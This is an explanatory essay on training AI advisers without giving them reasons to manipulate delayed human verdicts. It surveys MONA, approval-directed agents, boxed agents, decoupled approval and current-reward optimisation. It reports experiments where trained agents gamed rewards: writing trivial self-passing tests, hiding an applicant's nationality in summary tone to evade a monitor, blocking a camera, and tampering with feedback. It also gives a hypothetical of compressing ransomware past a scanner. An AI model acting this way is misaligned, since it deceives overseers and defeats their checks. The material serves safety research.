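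### Real reviewers and a real delay

None of these studies combines real reviewers, a real delay before the verdict, and a system that trains on the verdict and can interact with the reviewers during the delay. An experiment with all three could use old contracts whose results the researchers know but the reviewers don't. The AI adviser would write arguments for renewal, some sound and some with planted flaws. It would then work alongside the reviewers for a month while the researchers gradually released the delivery records.

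The researchers would need at least two advisers, one trained on same-day verdicts and one on the later verdicts, and each would have contact with only half of its reviewers. Contact with either adviser might raise approval of flawed arguments, since language models can be persuasive without this training. If contact raised approval much more for the adviser trained on later verdicts, the training would be the likely cause. The researchers would also have to measure approval of sound arguments, because an adviser that explains the file honestly should help reviewers approve those and reject the flawed ones.

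Training the adviser would take much more work than measuring the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval of flawed arguments from 30% to 45%, the researchers would need about 160 flawed arguments in each group. For training, Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each of their shopping-style tasks. If a panel of three people spent an hour on each verdict, 10,000 verdicts would take 30,000 person-hours. Waiting for each month's verdicts would also limit the adviser to twelve updates a year.

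A cheaper version would train the adviser with simulated reviewers over a simulated month, then test it on real people with a real delay. This would show whether influence learned in simulation works on a human panel, but not whether the adviser would learn it from human verdicts. Williams and colleagues avoided real users partly for ethical reasons. Contract reviews are less dangerous than conversations about drugs, but participants would still have to agree to work with a system that might manipulate them. Knowing this could make them read its summaries more carefully than an ordinary panel would.

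## Approval given on foresight alone

An experiment of that kind would be slow and expensive, but developers can avoid the risk it would measure by never rewarding the adviser for how things turn out. They can instead ask an overseer how useful an action is likely to be and use that estimate as the reward. The overseer can take an hour or a month to answer. As long as the adviser has no contact with the overseer during that time, nothing it does later can change the reward for its argument.

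### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano proposed an early version of this idea in 2014. In the proposal, which Arbital's *Approval directed agents* sets out, an agent called Arthur takes the action that its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after thinking about it for a long time. Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice because Arthur predicts his ratings. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents, and Arthur can decide in a fraction of a second based on the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought.

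Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able one limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh considers good, even if better ones exist. Christiano thought that errors in such a system would do less harm than giving an agent the wrong goal. If Hugh didn't care and gave careless ratings, Arthur would do careless work and someone would soon notice. An agent with the wrong goal would pursue it skilfully and have a reason to hide the mistake.

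Christiano allowed the imagined Hugh "the benefit of hindsight", and one version of the scheme let the real Hugh enter ratings after the event. His own example shows a danger of using hindsight. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, the ratings take no account of how bad a collapse would be. Crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses.

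Christiano suggested giving the top rating to whichever action was best based on what was known beforehand, or penalising a disastrous crossing far more than needless caution. A panel that marks each renewal only as right or wrong in hindsight would encourage the adviser to take the same kind of gamble.

### Judging the plan before it runs

In 2026, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained why Christiano's proposal might remove the motive to manipulate, building on a comparison that Abram Demski drew in 2018. If a machine picks whichever plan will get the highest score from its scoring program after the plan has run, then rewriting the program to give high scores is an excellent plan. If the machine instead applies its present program to each plan before acting, the rewrite scores badly, because the present program gives no credit for inflated scores later.

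The same change works when the evaluator is a person rather than a program. An agent that maximises someone's future evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. If that person instead evaluates plans in advance, they will generally reject those that involve brainwashing them.

Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest, and Hugh might never find out. But Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the trick itself, and drops the idea.

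Byrnes also described two difficulties, which he does not claim to have solved. No person can inspect the billions of plans a capable system would consider, so the system needs a learned model of the person, and that model may predict approval for plans the person would not approve. The person also has to understand the plan, which is unlikely if it concerns a technology nobody has invented. A commenter added that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. This applies to any reward that leaves out consequences. A judge who overrates small suppliers will keep rewarding advice to use them, no matter how many go bankrupt, unless the judge learns of the bankruptcies in some other way.

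### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At each step, Farquhar and colleagues train the system to maximise the sum of two rewards:

π(s_i) = argmax_a [ r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) ]

The immediate reward r^I is the reward the task itself gives at that step, which is often zero until the end. The approval r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For a summary the adviser writes on day twelve, r^I might be 0 and r^A might be a staff member's estimate of how much the summary will help the panel. Training never credits an earlier action with a later reward.

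Both MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning can produce systems that prepare for the future. In ordinary training, the system learns by trying things and seeing which ones lead to reward, so it can learn a plan that nobody understands. MONA relies instead on the overseer's foresight, and a plan that makes no sense to the overseer earns no extra approval.

The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human scores, a model trained on such scores, or a language model that applies written principles. The system may explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this gives the system more opportunity to talk the overseer into approving. The overseer must not use direct observations of the action's consequences. This rules out a common way to automate feedback, in which developers run a task to the end and use the result to judge how good each step was.

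This rule allows small exceptions. In the discussion of the launch post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended that the overseer of an agent that operates a computer see the screen that appears immediately after an action. This would prevent simple errors, such as approving a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table.

Approval based on foresight can reward careful work even if the overseer judges arguments less accurately than a panel with hindsight would. In the earlier example with invented numbers, careful work lowered the adviser's payoff by 0.10, shaping the file lowered it by 0.05, and a panel with an honest file approved 70% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones. Suppose reviewers who see only the sealed file approve 60% of sound arguments and 45% of flawed ones. Careful work then has a payoff of 0.50 and careless work 0.45. Shaping the file lowers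 either payoff by 0.05, because the reviewers never see what the adviser adds during the month. Careful, honest work has the highest payoff whenever the reviewers' two approval rates differ by more than 0.10. If the adviser can word flawed arguments so that reviewers approve them as often as sound ones, careless work has the highest payoff again.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem described earlier rules out a control incentive on later states and rewards, because they do not affect how the current action is scored. The incentive remains for the current state and both parts of the current reward.

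The system can still gain approval by misleading the overseer about the action they are judging. Farquhar and colleagues call this *single-step reward hacking*, and MONA does not prevent it. The shopping chatbot that made up 8K televisions raised its rating within the same conversation that the evaluator rated. Keeping later outcomes out of the reward would not reduce the reward for that lie, whereas Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings did.

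Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they think single steps are easier to judge. A longer sequence gives a system more ways to undermine the evaluation and can lead to situations no human has seen before. They would combine MONA with *scalable oversight*, methods that use AI to help people judge difficult work.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained system will avoid multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed together to earn the high reward. The first step might look good to the overseer for other reasons. A system could also carry over a goal from earlier training and choose an action that commits its later selves to pursuing it. A longer planning horizon generally earns more reward, but there are exceptions. In one small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead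 earns −91.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each main comparison, both methods received the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier actions.

The first setting was a programming task in two steps. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a problem and wrote ten tests that a correct solution should pass, then wrote the solution. A second copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the solution was the share of those ten tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. To measure real performance, the researchers ran the solutions on separate tests kept out of training.

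Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it had learned to cheat. When a problem asked for a function that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then a function that passed every test by returning its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote varied tests and a function that actually sorted. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests.

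In the AXRP interview, Filan asked why MONA agents don't write trivial tests, since such tests are correct and should get full marks. Lindner replied that the model wasn't inclined to write them at the start, and MONA gave it no incentive to begin. Lindner also said the rater probably gave thorough tests higher marks, even though its instructions covered only validity and correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner argued that a human overseer would also dislike ten identical tests, which seems reasonable, but the result still depends partly on the rater applying a better standard than its instructions specified.

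The agents sometimes also found a single-step hack, a solution that listed each test input and returned its expected answer. The length penalty, which was separate from MONA, limited this.

### Loan decisions and a hidden nationality

The second setting tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning from a monitor. The researchers generated fictional loan applications from English and Welsh applicants. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. The agent first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The agent then saw only this summary and accepted or rejected the loan, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that knew nothing about nationality could earn at most 0.4 per application on average.

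Ordinary training raised the agent's score well above 0.4, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It praised "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when summarising a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, to English, it warned about "very little disposable income". Such changes greatly reduced the agent's reward, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

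In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, so mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The agent trained in the ordinary way still kept nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided the subject before this training began. Hidden reasoning can therefore appear without a penalty for getting caught, at least in this task.

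Filan raised a doubt about MONA here too, because any summary might carry faint traces of nationality by chance, and MONA rewards the agent in the second step for decoding them. Lindner guessed that the agent might learn to do this with stronger training, though it did not in the reported runs.

### Blocking the camera

The third setting was a small grid puzzle that allowed the researchers to study longer plans. The agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one of the two boxes, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first.

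The researchers set the approval by calculating how promising each position was for a policy that behaves as intended. They could then worsen the overseer's foresight by adding random noise, and vary how many steps ahead the agent planned. With accurate foresight and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box, but with a long horizon it blocked the camera. As the noise increased, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it did the task well without cheating over a range of horizons.

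The researchers also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behaviour under MONA. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick. When blocking the camera required more boxes, and so more moves, longer horizons became safe. Developers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a conservatively short horizon.

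Farquhar and colleagues report inconclusive results from a fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including opening bids that secretly signalled how much they could pay. They never settled on any of these, so ordinary training produced no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

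The settings are also easier than the contract case. The two language tasks last only two steps, and the researchers designed all three main settings so that cheating would earn more reward and they could recognise it.

### When a frozen model finishes the task

In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. A model whose parameters stayed fixed during training read each summary and made a loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained one step at a time, so its summary got no credit for the agent's own later decision.

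The reward hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the result. The frozen model responded to encouraging and discouraging descriptions as it always had, with no stake in the outcome and no information about the agent's strategy.

The theorem does not rule this out, because a path runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the reward. This can happen without a long delay, since the frozen model can answer in seconds. Once the system's reward for this step depends on what happens next, the system has an incentive to influence it, even if someone else takes the next step.

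The contract developers might try the same shortcut. After each new argument, they could have an old, frozen copy of the adviser act out a simulated month, then show a panel the simulated file. The new adviser couldn't benefit from its own conduct during that month because it wouldn't take part in it. But it could learn that ending an argument with praise for flexibility leads the frozen copy to record late deliveries as "rescheduled". Liang and colleagues' simulated customers can be influenced in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan result as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback.

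Since a frozen model responds to tone without any training, the agent's trick in the main experiment may have been a single-step hack that needed no cooperation between its two steps. To check, the researchers gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model and measured how much worse it did than the agent. Early in ordinary training the gap was small, so the agent was mostly exploiting reactions that the base model already had. Later the gap grew to about half of the agent's reward. By then the agent had learned a two-step plan, in which its summaries carried information that it could read and the frozen model partly missed.

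### Six ways to construct approval

Developers who adopt MONA therefore have to decide how the overseer will look ahead. Farquhar and colleagues list six possibilities, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help. This is very safe but restrictive, because the overseer has to be able to complete the whole plan.
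2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without watching what it does next. People can often judge plans that they couldn't have made. The main experiments used this kind of approval, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team.
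4. The overseer actually finishes the task, either in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the result. This prevents hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. But the system can still nudge the overseer into completing one unawares, as it did with the frozen model.
5. The AI system finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the simulated result. Training can then reward any hack that works in the simulator, and gives no encouragement to those that depend on something the simulator lacks.
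6. The AI system finishes the task in reality, and the overseer works out the approval from the reward it earned. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The contract panel, which reads about a real month of the adviser's work before it rates the argument, is close to the last of these. Semi-myopia is also close to it, since it scores each action separately but only after all the events have happened. The order rests on argument for now, because the experiments tested only a few points along it.

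Approval can also depend on outcomes that the overseer has only predicted. Filan imagined an AI system that makes chemicals, one of which leaves him slightly woozy and generous with his ratings. When he tries to predict how the work will turn out, he foresees that he will rate it highly, takes this as a good sign and approves it now. Training then makes the next batch a little stronger. Lindner agreed that the approval would fail in this case, because the prediction makes it depend on the future rating.

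Filan concluded that the danger is greatest when an overseer can foresee that a plan will earn a high reward but not how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve a step towards it, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick behind it will refuse. Lindner thought this partial foresight would be less common than either extreme, although he granted that a prediction market could produce it.

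### Whether a prediction market counts as foresight

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, are a test of how strict the rule should be. The MONA paper and the launch post both list them among the acceptable sources of slow approval, but the paper later warns, in discussing the six constructions, against relying on them too readily. In the loan task, some traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and bet that the agent would earn a high reward. The overseer would see a high price and approve without learning why the price was high.

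A commenter on the launch post made this objection, and Shah agreed that with a prediction market, one can no longer say that individual humans understand the strategy. A few months later, the team went further and wrote that the overseer cannot rate outcomes forecast by a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, because this would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we ask what the traders are betting on. In a market on whether the panel will approve the renewal, traders would profit from noticing that the adviser keeps the delivery log. The price would rise because of the manipulation, and approval based on that price would reward it. A market on whether the supplier has enough lorries gives the adviser less to exploit, and the judge could use the price as one fact among others when deciding whether the argument makes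 sense. Even then, someone has to settle the bets from a record that the adviser cannot write.

### Approval from a learned model

In practice, developers would train a model to give most of the approval, because people can't rate every step. Heath (2026) tried this in the camera puzzle in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released data. Agents trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. MONA agents with ideal approval never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. This check isn't an independent replication, because it didn't involve a new training run.

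Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two small classifiers. One predicted the chance that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run with learned approval, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

As Heath notes, that is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has few opportunities to cheat. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he tested most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or one that exploits the classifiers' mistakes.

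The design also requires examples that someone has already labelled as cheating. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating, so a learned approver for those cases would need a different source of training data. The ideal approval in the original puzzle has a similar limitation, because the researchers calculated it from a policy they knew was correct.

### What foresight fails to reward

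The method's drawback is that systems will not learn good strategies whose value no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards how good it was. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably not have encouraged it. AlphaGo could learn such a move safely through ordinary training because the rules of Go define exactly who has won. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling move that earns a high reward may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer can't necessarily tell which.

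Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that move 37 was the best example, because Lee did not dismiss it when he saw it and commentators began to make sense of it fairly quickly. He thought some of the openings that Go programs have discovered were better examples, because their point becomes clear only about ten moves later, in a game of around 200. He proposed training a Go program with approval from a model that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. He expected systems trained with this kind of approval to become clearly superhuman at some tasks, because he often recognises good research proposals that he would not have thought of himself.

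There is a mathematical basis for expecting some improvement. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total reward that an expert would go on to earn from the resulting position. The system then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system which does this at every step earns at least as much from any position as the expert would. If the expert is already optimal, so is the system.

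But this optimum is defined by the reward, including its flaws. In the camera puzzle, the policy that earns the most reward blocks the camera. Filan noted that approval that exactly matched the long-run value of the real reward would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The approval has to come from an overseer who knows what the designers want, and safety then depends on that overseer's judgement differing from the reward where the reward departs from what they want.

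How much performance developers lose depends on how much they can foresee, which varies widely between tasks. In the study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers preferred the AI system's research ideas as written proposals, but the ideas lost that lead once researchers had carried them out. Training on the reviewers' first scores would have rewarded some of the wrong ideas, even without manipulation. For the contract, reviewers could spend a month on the cost projections and find the flaw that the judge suspected, but they would still have to guess about the deliveries.

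### Advice on using the method

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because they judged that those systems did little serious reward hacking and that developers could usually notice it and correct the reward. They recommended better monitoring first. Their advice would change as systems became able to hide their behaviour, act in ways developers could not undo, or resist correction.

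Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the limits of monitoring with an agent that earns money by sending e-mails containing ransomware. A simple scanner would catch the malicious code. If developers penalised the agent for each alarm, ordinary training could teach it to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compression would not look like progress to an overseer who had never thought about scanners. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They therefore see a use for MONA even in the near term, in cases where developers can't tolerate a few disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

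Lindner said that developers typically train chatbots on ratings of single responses, which is close to MONA. MONA differs more from common practice when an agent works through a long task. Developers might stop the agent after an hour and rate whether its approach is promising, instead of letting it work for a day and rewarding the result. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not reverse. Many developers already reward individual steps in long tasks, but they usually train the system to maximise the sum of those rewards. The agents that wrote trivial tests and encoded nationality were trained this way.

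Lindner said in 2025 that he most wanted a demonstration in a realistic setting, where the aim was to build the best possible agent rather than to provoke a particular hack. In the discussion of the launch post, Shah wrote that the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue. Heath's pilot addresses how to construct approval, but only within the camera puzzle.

The advice to monitor first would work better for some of the contract adviser's behaviour than for the rest. An auditor can catch a false entry in the delivery log by comparing the log with the supplier's own records. It is much harder to detect a summary in which every sentence is true but the tone favours renewal, and the loan experiment shows that training on a later result can produce this kind of slant.

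## Using later verdicts without paying the action on them

Foresight approval excludes everything the panel learns during the month from the adviser's reward. This can lose important information, such as a finding that half the deliveries came late. Several designs retain part of this knowledge but cut a causal link between what the adviser does and how people later rate it. They cut different links, so they differ in what the panel can still use and what the adviser can still gain.

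### Sealing the record and the reviewers

In the simplest design, the organisation keeps the adviser away from the panel members and every document they will read, from the day the adviser submits its argument until the verdict. A clerk copies the delivery dates from the carrier's receipts, and the panel sits in another office. The panel still learns how the supplier performed, and the adviser can keep working elsewhere in the organisation.

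Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out a very strict version of this approach. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward.

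The agent can't affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it was trying to get. Outside power would therefore be useless to it, even if it knew exactly how to gain it. Inside the room, it still has a reason to convince the operator because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the reward favours correct answers only as far as the operator can recognise them.

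The barrier is also incomplete, because the rewards for a finished episode remain in the computer's memory. The agent might consider tricking the operator into starting a process, after the operator leaves, that eventually changes the memory cell holding its reward. The agent can't learn from experience that this would be pointless. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the reward the operator gave has always equalled the reward the computer stored, so the agent's data don't show which one it should maximise.

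Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent prefer models of the world that use little memory to predict an episode's rewards. A model that also tracks events outside the room should need more memory. If that assumption holds, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases. The proof covers only the long run, and the agent would take far too much computation to build.

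All of this depends on settling the reward before the operator leaves. A later paper on the same agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives the condition as a belief that there is "no more reward once the door to the room opens". Suppose the contract developers put the adviser in such a room but base its reward on the panel's verdict, thirty days after the door opens. The adviser does nothing during those thirty days. But the operator carries its argument out of the room, and the argument can ask for things. It might recommend a lenient manager to supervise the renewal, or propose a definition of "late" that excuses most delays. A path now runs

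argument → operator → outside world → file and panel → verdict

and this gives the adviser a possible control incentive on everything along it, as with the earlier offer to keep the delivery log. Like the frozen model in the loan experiment, the operator needn't know about the plan.

Moving the verdict to a later episode doesn't help. BoMAI acts only for the current episode's reward, so a verdict that arrives in episode 12 gives it no reason to argue better in episode 11. To use the verdict to train BoMAI's arguments, the developers have to include it in episode 11's reward, which in effect extends episode 11 until the panel meets.

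Isolating the panel is still worthwhile. The adviser in the earlier example took 500 actions during the month, and good isolation prevents all of them from influencing the verdict. It doesn't remove the effects of the argument itself, some of which the panel is supposed to judge.

### Rating an action that nobody carried out

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, assume that the agent can interfere with any feedback it receives, and they change which action the feedback is about.

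One way to get an honest rating is to ask before acting. The agent describes what it proposes to do, a person rates the proposal, and only then does the agent act. Even if the action would corrupt the rater, the rating already exists. But the agent then has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait. At each step, the training program does the following:

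1. It observes the current state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from the policy π: an action a to carry out, and a query k to ask about.
3. It carries out a, asks the overseer how good k would be in state s, and receives a rating d, which a may have distorted.
4. It changes the policy's parameters θ by α d ∇ log π(k | s).

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(k | s) makes k more probable, and α sets the step size. A high rating therefore makes the query more probable but doesn't directly change the probability of the action the agent carried out. If k and a were always the same action, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

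Now suppose that the distortion adds the same amount to any rating. Write δ(s, k) for the honest approval of k, and c for the distortion, which depends on what a did but not on the question. The rating is δ(s, k) + c, and leaving out the constant α, the average change to the parameters is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because the program drew a and k independently, so c tells us nothing about k. Its second factor is zero:

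E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so making some more probable makes others less probable by the same total. The distortion therefore cancels out, and the average change is the same as it would be with honest ratings. In ordinary training, c depends on the action whose probability is changing, so the split isn't possible and the distortion remains.

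Suppose the adviser can write a plain memo or a flattering one. An honest overseer would rate the plain memo 0.6 and the flattering one 0.3, but reading the flattering one puts the overseer in a mood that adds 0.5 to the next rating, whatever it is about. Under ordinary training, the plain memo gets 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8, so training favors flattery. Under decoupled approval, if the adviser flatters a fraction q of the time, a query about the plain memo gets 0.6 + 0.5q on average and a query about the flattering one gets 0.3 + 0.5q, so the plain memo averages 0.3 higher whatever q is. Individual ratings become noisier, so training may take longer.

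Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or carry. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
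| Myopic approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before any decoupling. Agents trained on myopic approval moved the blocks if they came across them on the way to the apples, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced how often agents moved the blocks to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. With a second method, based on Q-learning, the rate fell from 26% to 12%.

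The researchers also trained an ordinary agent with a penalty from a tampering detector. The agent learned to shift each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. Decoupled approval needed no detector. But the overseer in these experiments was a network that had learned the value of each action from untampered rewards. A human panel would give far fewer and worse ratings.

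### Distorted answers and missing consequences

The cancellation fails when an action distorts some answers more than others. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise the ratings of queries about themselves "self-aggrandizing", and they think the additive assumption is too strong for many real settings. It is certainly too strong for the contract, because a memo that praises flexibility in a business partner makes renewal look better and dropping the supplier look worse, rather than adding the same amount to every rating.

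Drawing the two actions independently protects less here than it seems to, because both come from the same policy. If the adviser favours renewal nine times out of ten, in most months it will write memos that make renewal look good, and the developers will usually ask the panel about an argument for renewal.

Decoupling also makes hindsight less useful, because the panel may have to rate an action that wasn't taken. Suppose the adviser argues for renewal and the organisation renews. Thirty days later, the developers ask the panel to rate the query, which in this case is an argument for switching to a rival. The panel has seen a month of deliveries from the current supplier but none from the rival. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupled approval may be harder to give, because the supervisor has to work out what an action would have led to.

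Christiano describes the same difficulty in an essay on reward design. An overseer who compares two actions may want to see what each leads to, but usually only one can happen. The overseer has to guess about the other, which makes the comparison noisier.

The distortion would no longer cancel if the developers kept only the cases in which the query and the action happen to match, because the rated action would then always be the one that had the chance to influence the panel. The developers might still want to keep only these cases, since the panel can see real consequences in them.

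The panel still has some later information. After a month, it knows about events that would have happened whatever the adviser recommended, such as a fire at the supplier's factory, a rise in the price of steel, or the rival's late deliveries to other customers. These facts help the panel rate an argument that nobody followed, but it can't see how following that argument would have turned out.

### Ratings from an honest Hugh and a hacked one

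Christiano's agent Arthur relies on a similar separation, because Hugh also rates actions that Arthur doesn't take. In the earlier example, Arthur had a reason to hack Hugh only if it already thought a hack fairly likely. The exact threshold depends on how an honest and a hacked Hugh would rate the options. Suppose they would rate them as follows:

| Who gives the rating | Leaving Hugh alone (NULL) | Hacking Hugh (HACK) |
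|---|---|---|
| Honest Hugh | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hacked Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A one-step reward maximiser compares 0.9 with 1.0 and hacks Hugh.

Arthur weights the hacked ratings by p, its estimate of the chance of a hacked Hugh, and the honest ones by 1 − p. That gives 0.9 − 0.8p for leaving Hugh alone and 0.1 + 0.9p for hacking him, so hacking comes out ahead only if p is greater than 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47. (Christiano's own comment attaches the two probabilities the other way round, which seems to be a slip.)

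More generally, let g be the amount by which an honest Hugh prefers to be left alone, and h the amount by which a hacked Hugh prefers the hack. Arthur joins in only if his probability of a hack is above g/(g + h). Here g is 0.8 and h is 0.9. If hacking left Hugh only mildly in favour of it, with h = 0.1, Arthur would have to be 89% sure of a hack before joining in. If hacking raised all of Hugh's ratings without changing their order, Arthur would never join in.

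In Christiano's example of that last case, action X makes Hugh add 0.2 to all his ratings, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. A reward maximiser chooses X, because the extra 0.2 outweighs the 0.1. Arthur chooses Y whatever it expects, as in decoupled approval, where a distortion that favours no particular answer doesn't affect the choice.

Christiano didn't say where Arthur's expectation would come from, and thought it hard to know what would happen in practice. In decoupled approval, the corresponding number, p, is how often the policy currently hacks, because a hacked Hugh answers the query whenever the action carried out was a hack. If the policy hacks 1% of the time, queries about leaving Hugh alone earn 0.892 on average and queries about hacking earn 0.109, so training makes hacking rarer. If it already hacks more than 47% of the time, training makes hacking more common.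 This gives some support to Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their method may prevent tampering even when the distortion isn't additive, provided that self-aggrandizing actions start out rare.

That calculation assumes that each hack affects only one rating. Suppose instead that a hacked Hugh stays hacked until the end of the month, and that the adviser has a 1% chance of hacking him at each of its 500 steps. On average, a hacked Hugh then answers about 80% of the month's queries. If the policy can't distinguish the steps before a hack from the steps after it, training will make hacking more common, even though the adviser rarely tried it at the start. Influence on a panel's standards is likely to last in the same way.

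Outsiders can also create the expectation. If someone else is about to take over Hugh's terminal, Arthur may predict high ratings for helping that person, and so help them. In the contract case, the supplier might bribe the panel, and an adviser that expected the bribe would have a reason to write what the bribed panel wanted.

One of Christiano's protections is to define approval as the rating Hugh, the overseer, would give if the action didn't happen. This excludes ratings from a hacked Hugh, at least when the action itself would cause the hack. But it also prevents Hugh from seeing what the action led to, because he has to judge from a world where it never happened.

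### Today's standards for later events

The developers could also let the panel see what happened and stop it from using new standards. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the standards in force at that time. From time k until the end at time m, an ordinary agent tries to maximise

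R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

so it can gain by changing either the states or the standards. An agent that uses its current reward function maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

It predicts what will happen and scores all of it by the standards of time k, which it can no longer affect. For the contract, the staff would write down on day zero how they will judge the renewal, for example by the share of on-time deliveries and the cost compared with the forecast. On day thirty, someone applies those criteria to the month's results, so the adviser's score doesn't change if it has meanwhile taught everyone to tolerate delays.

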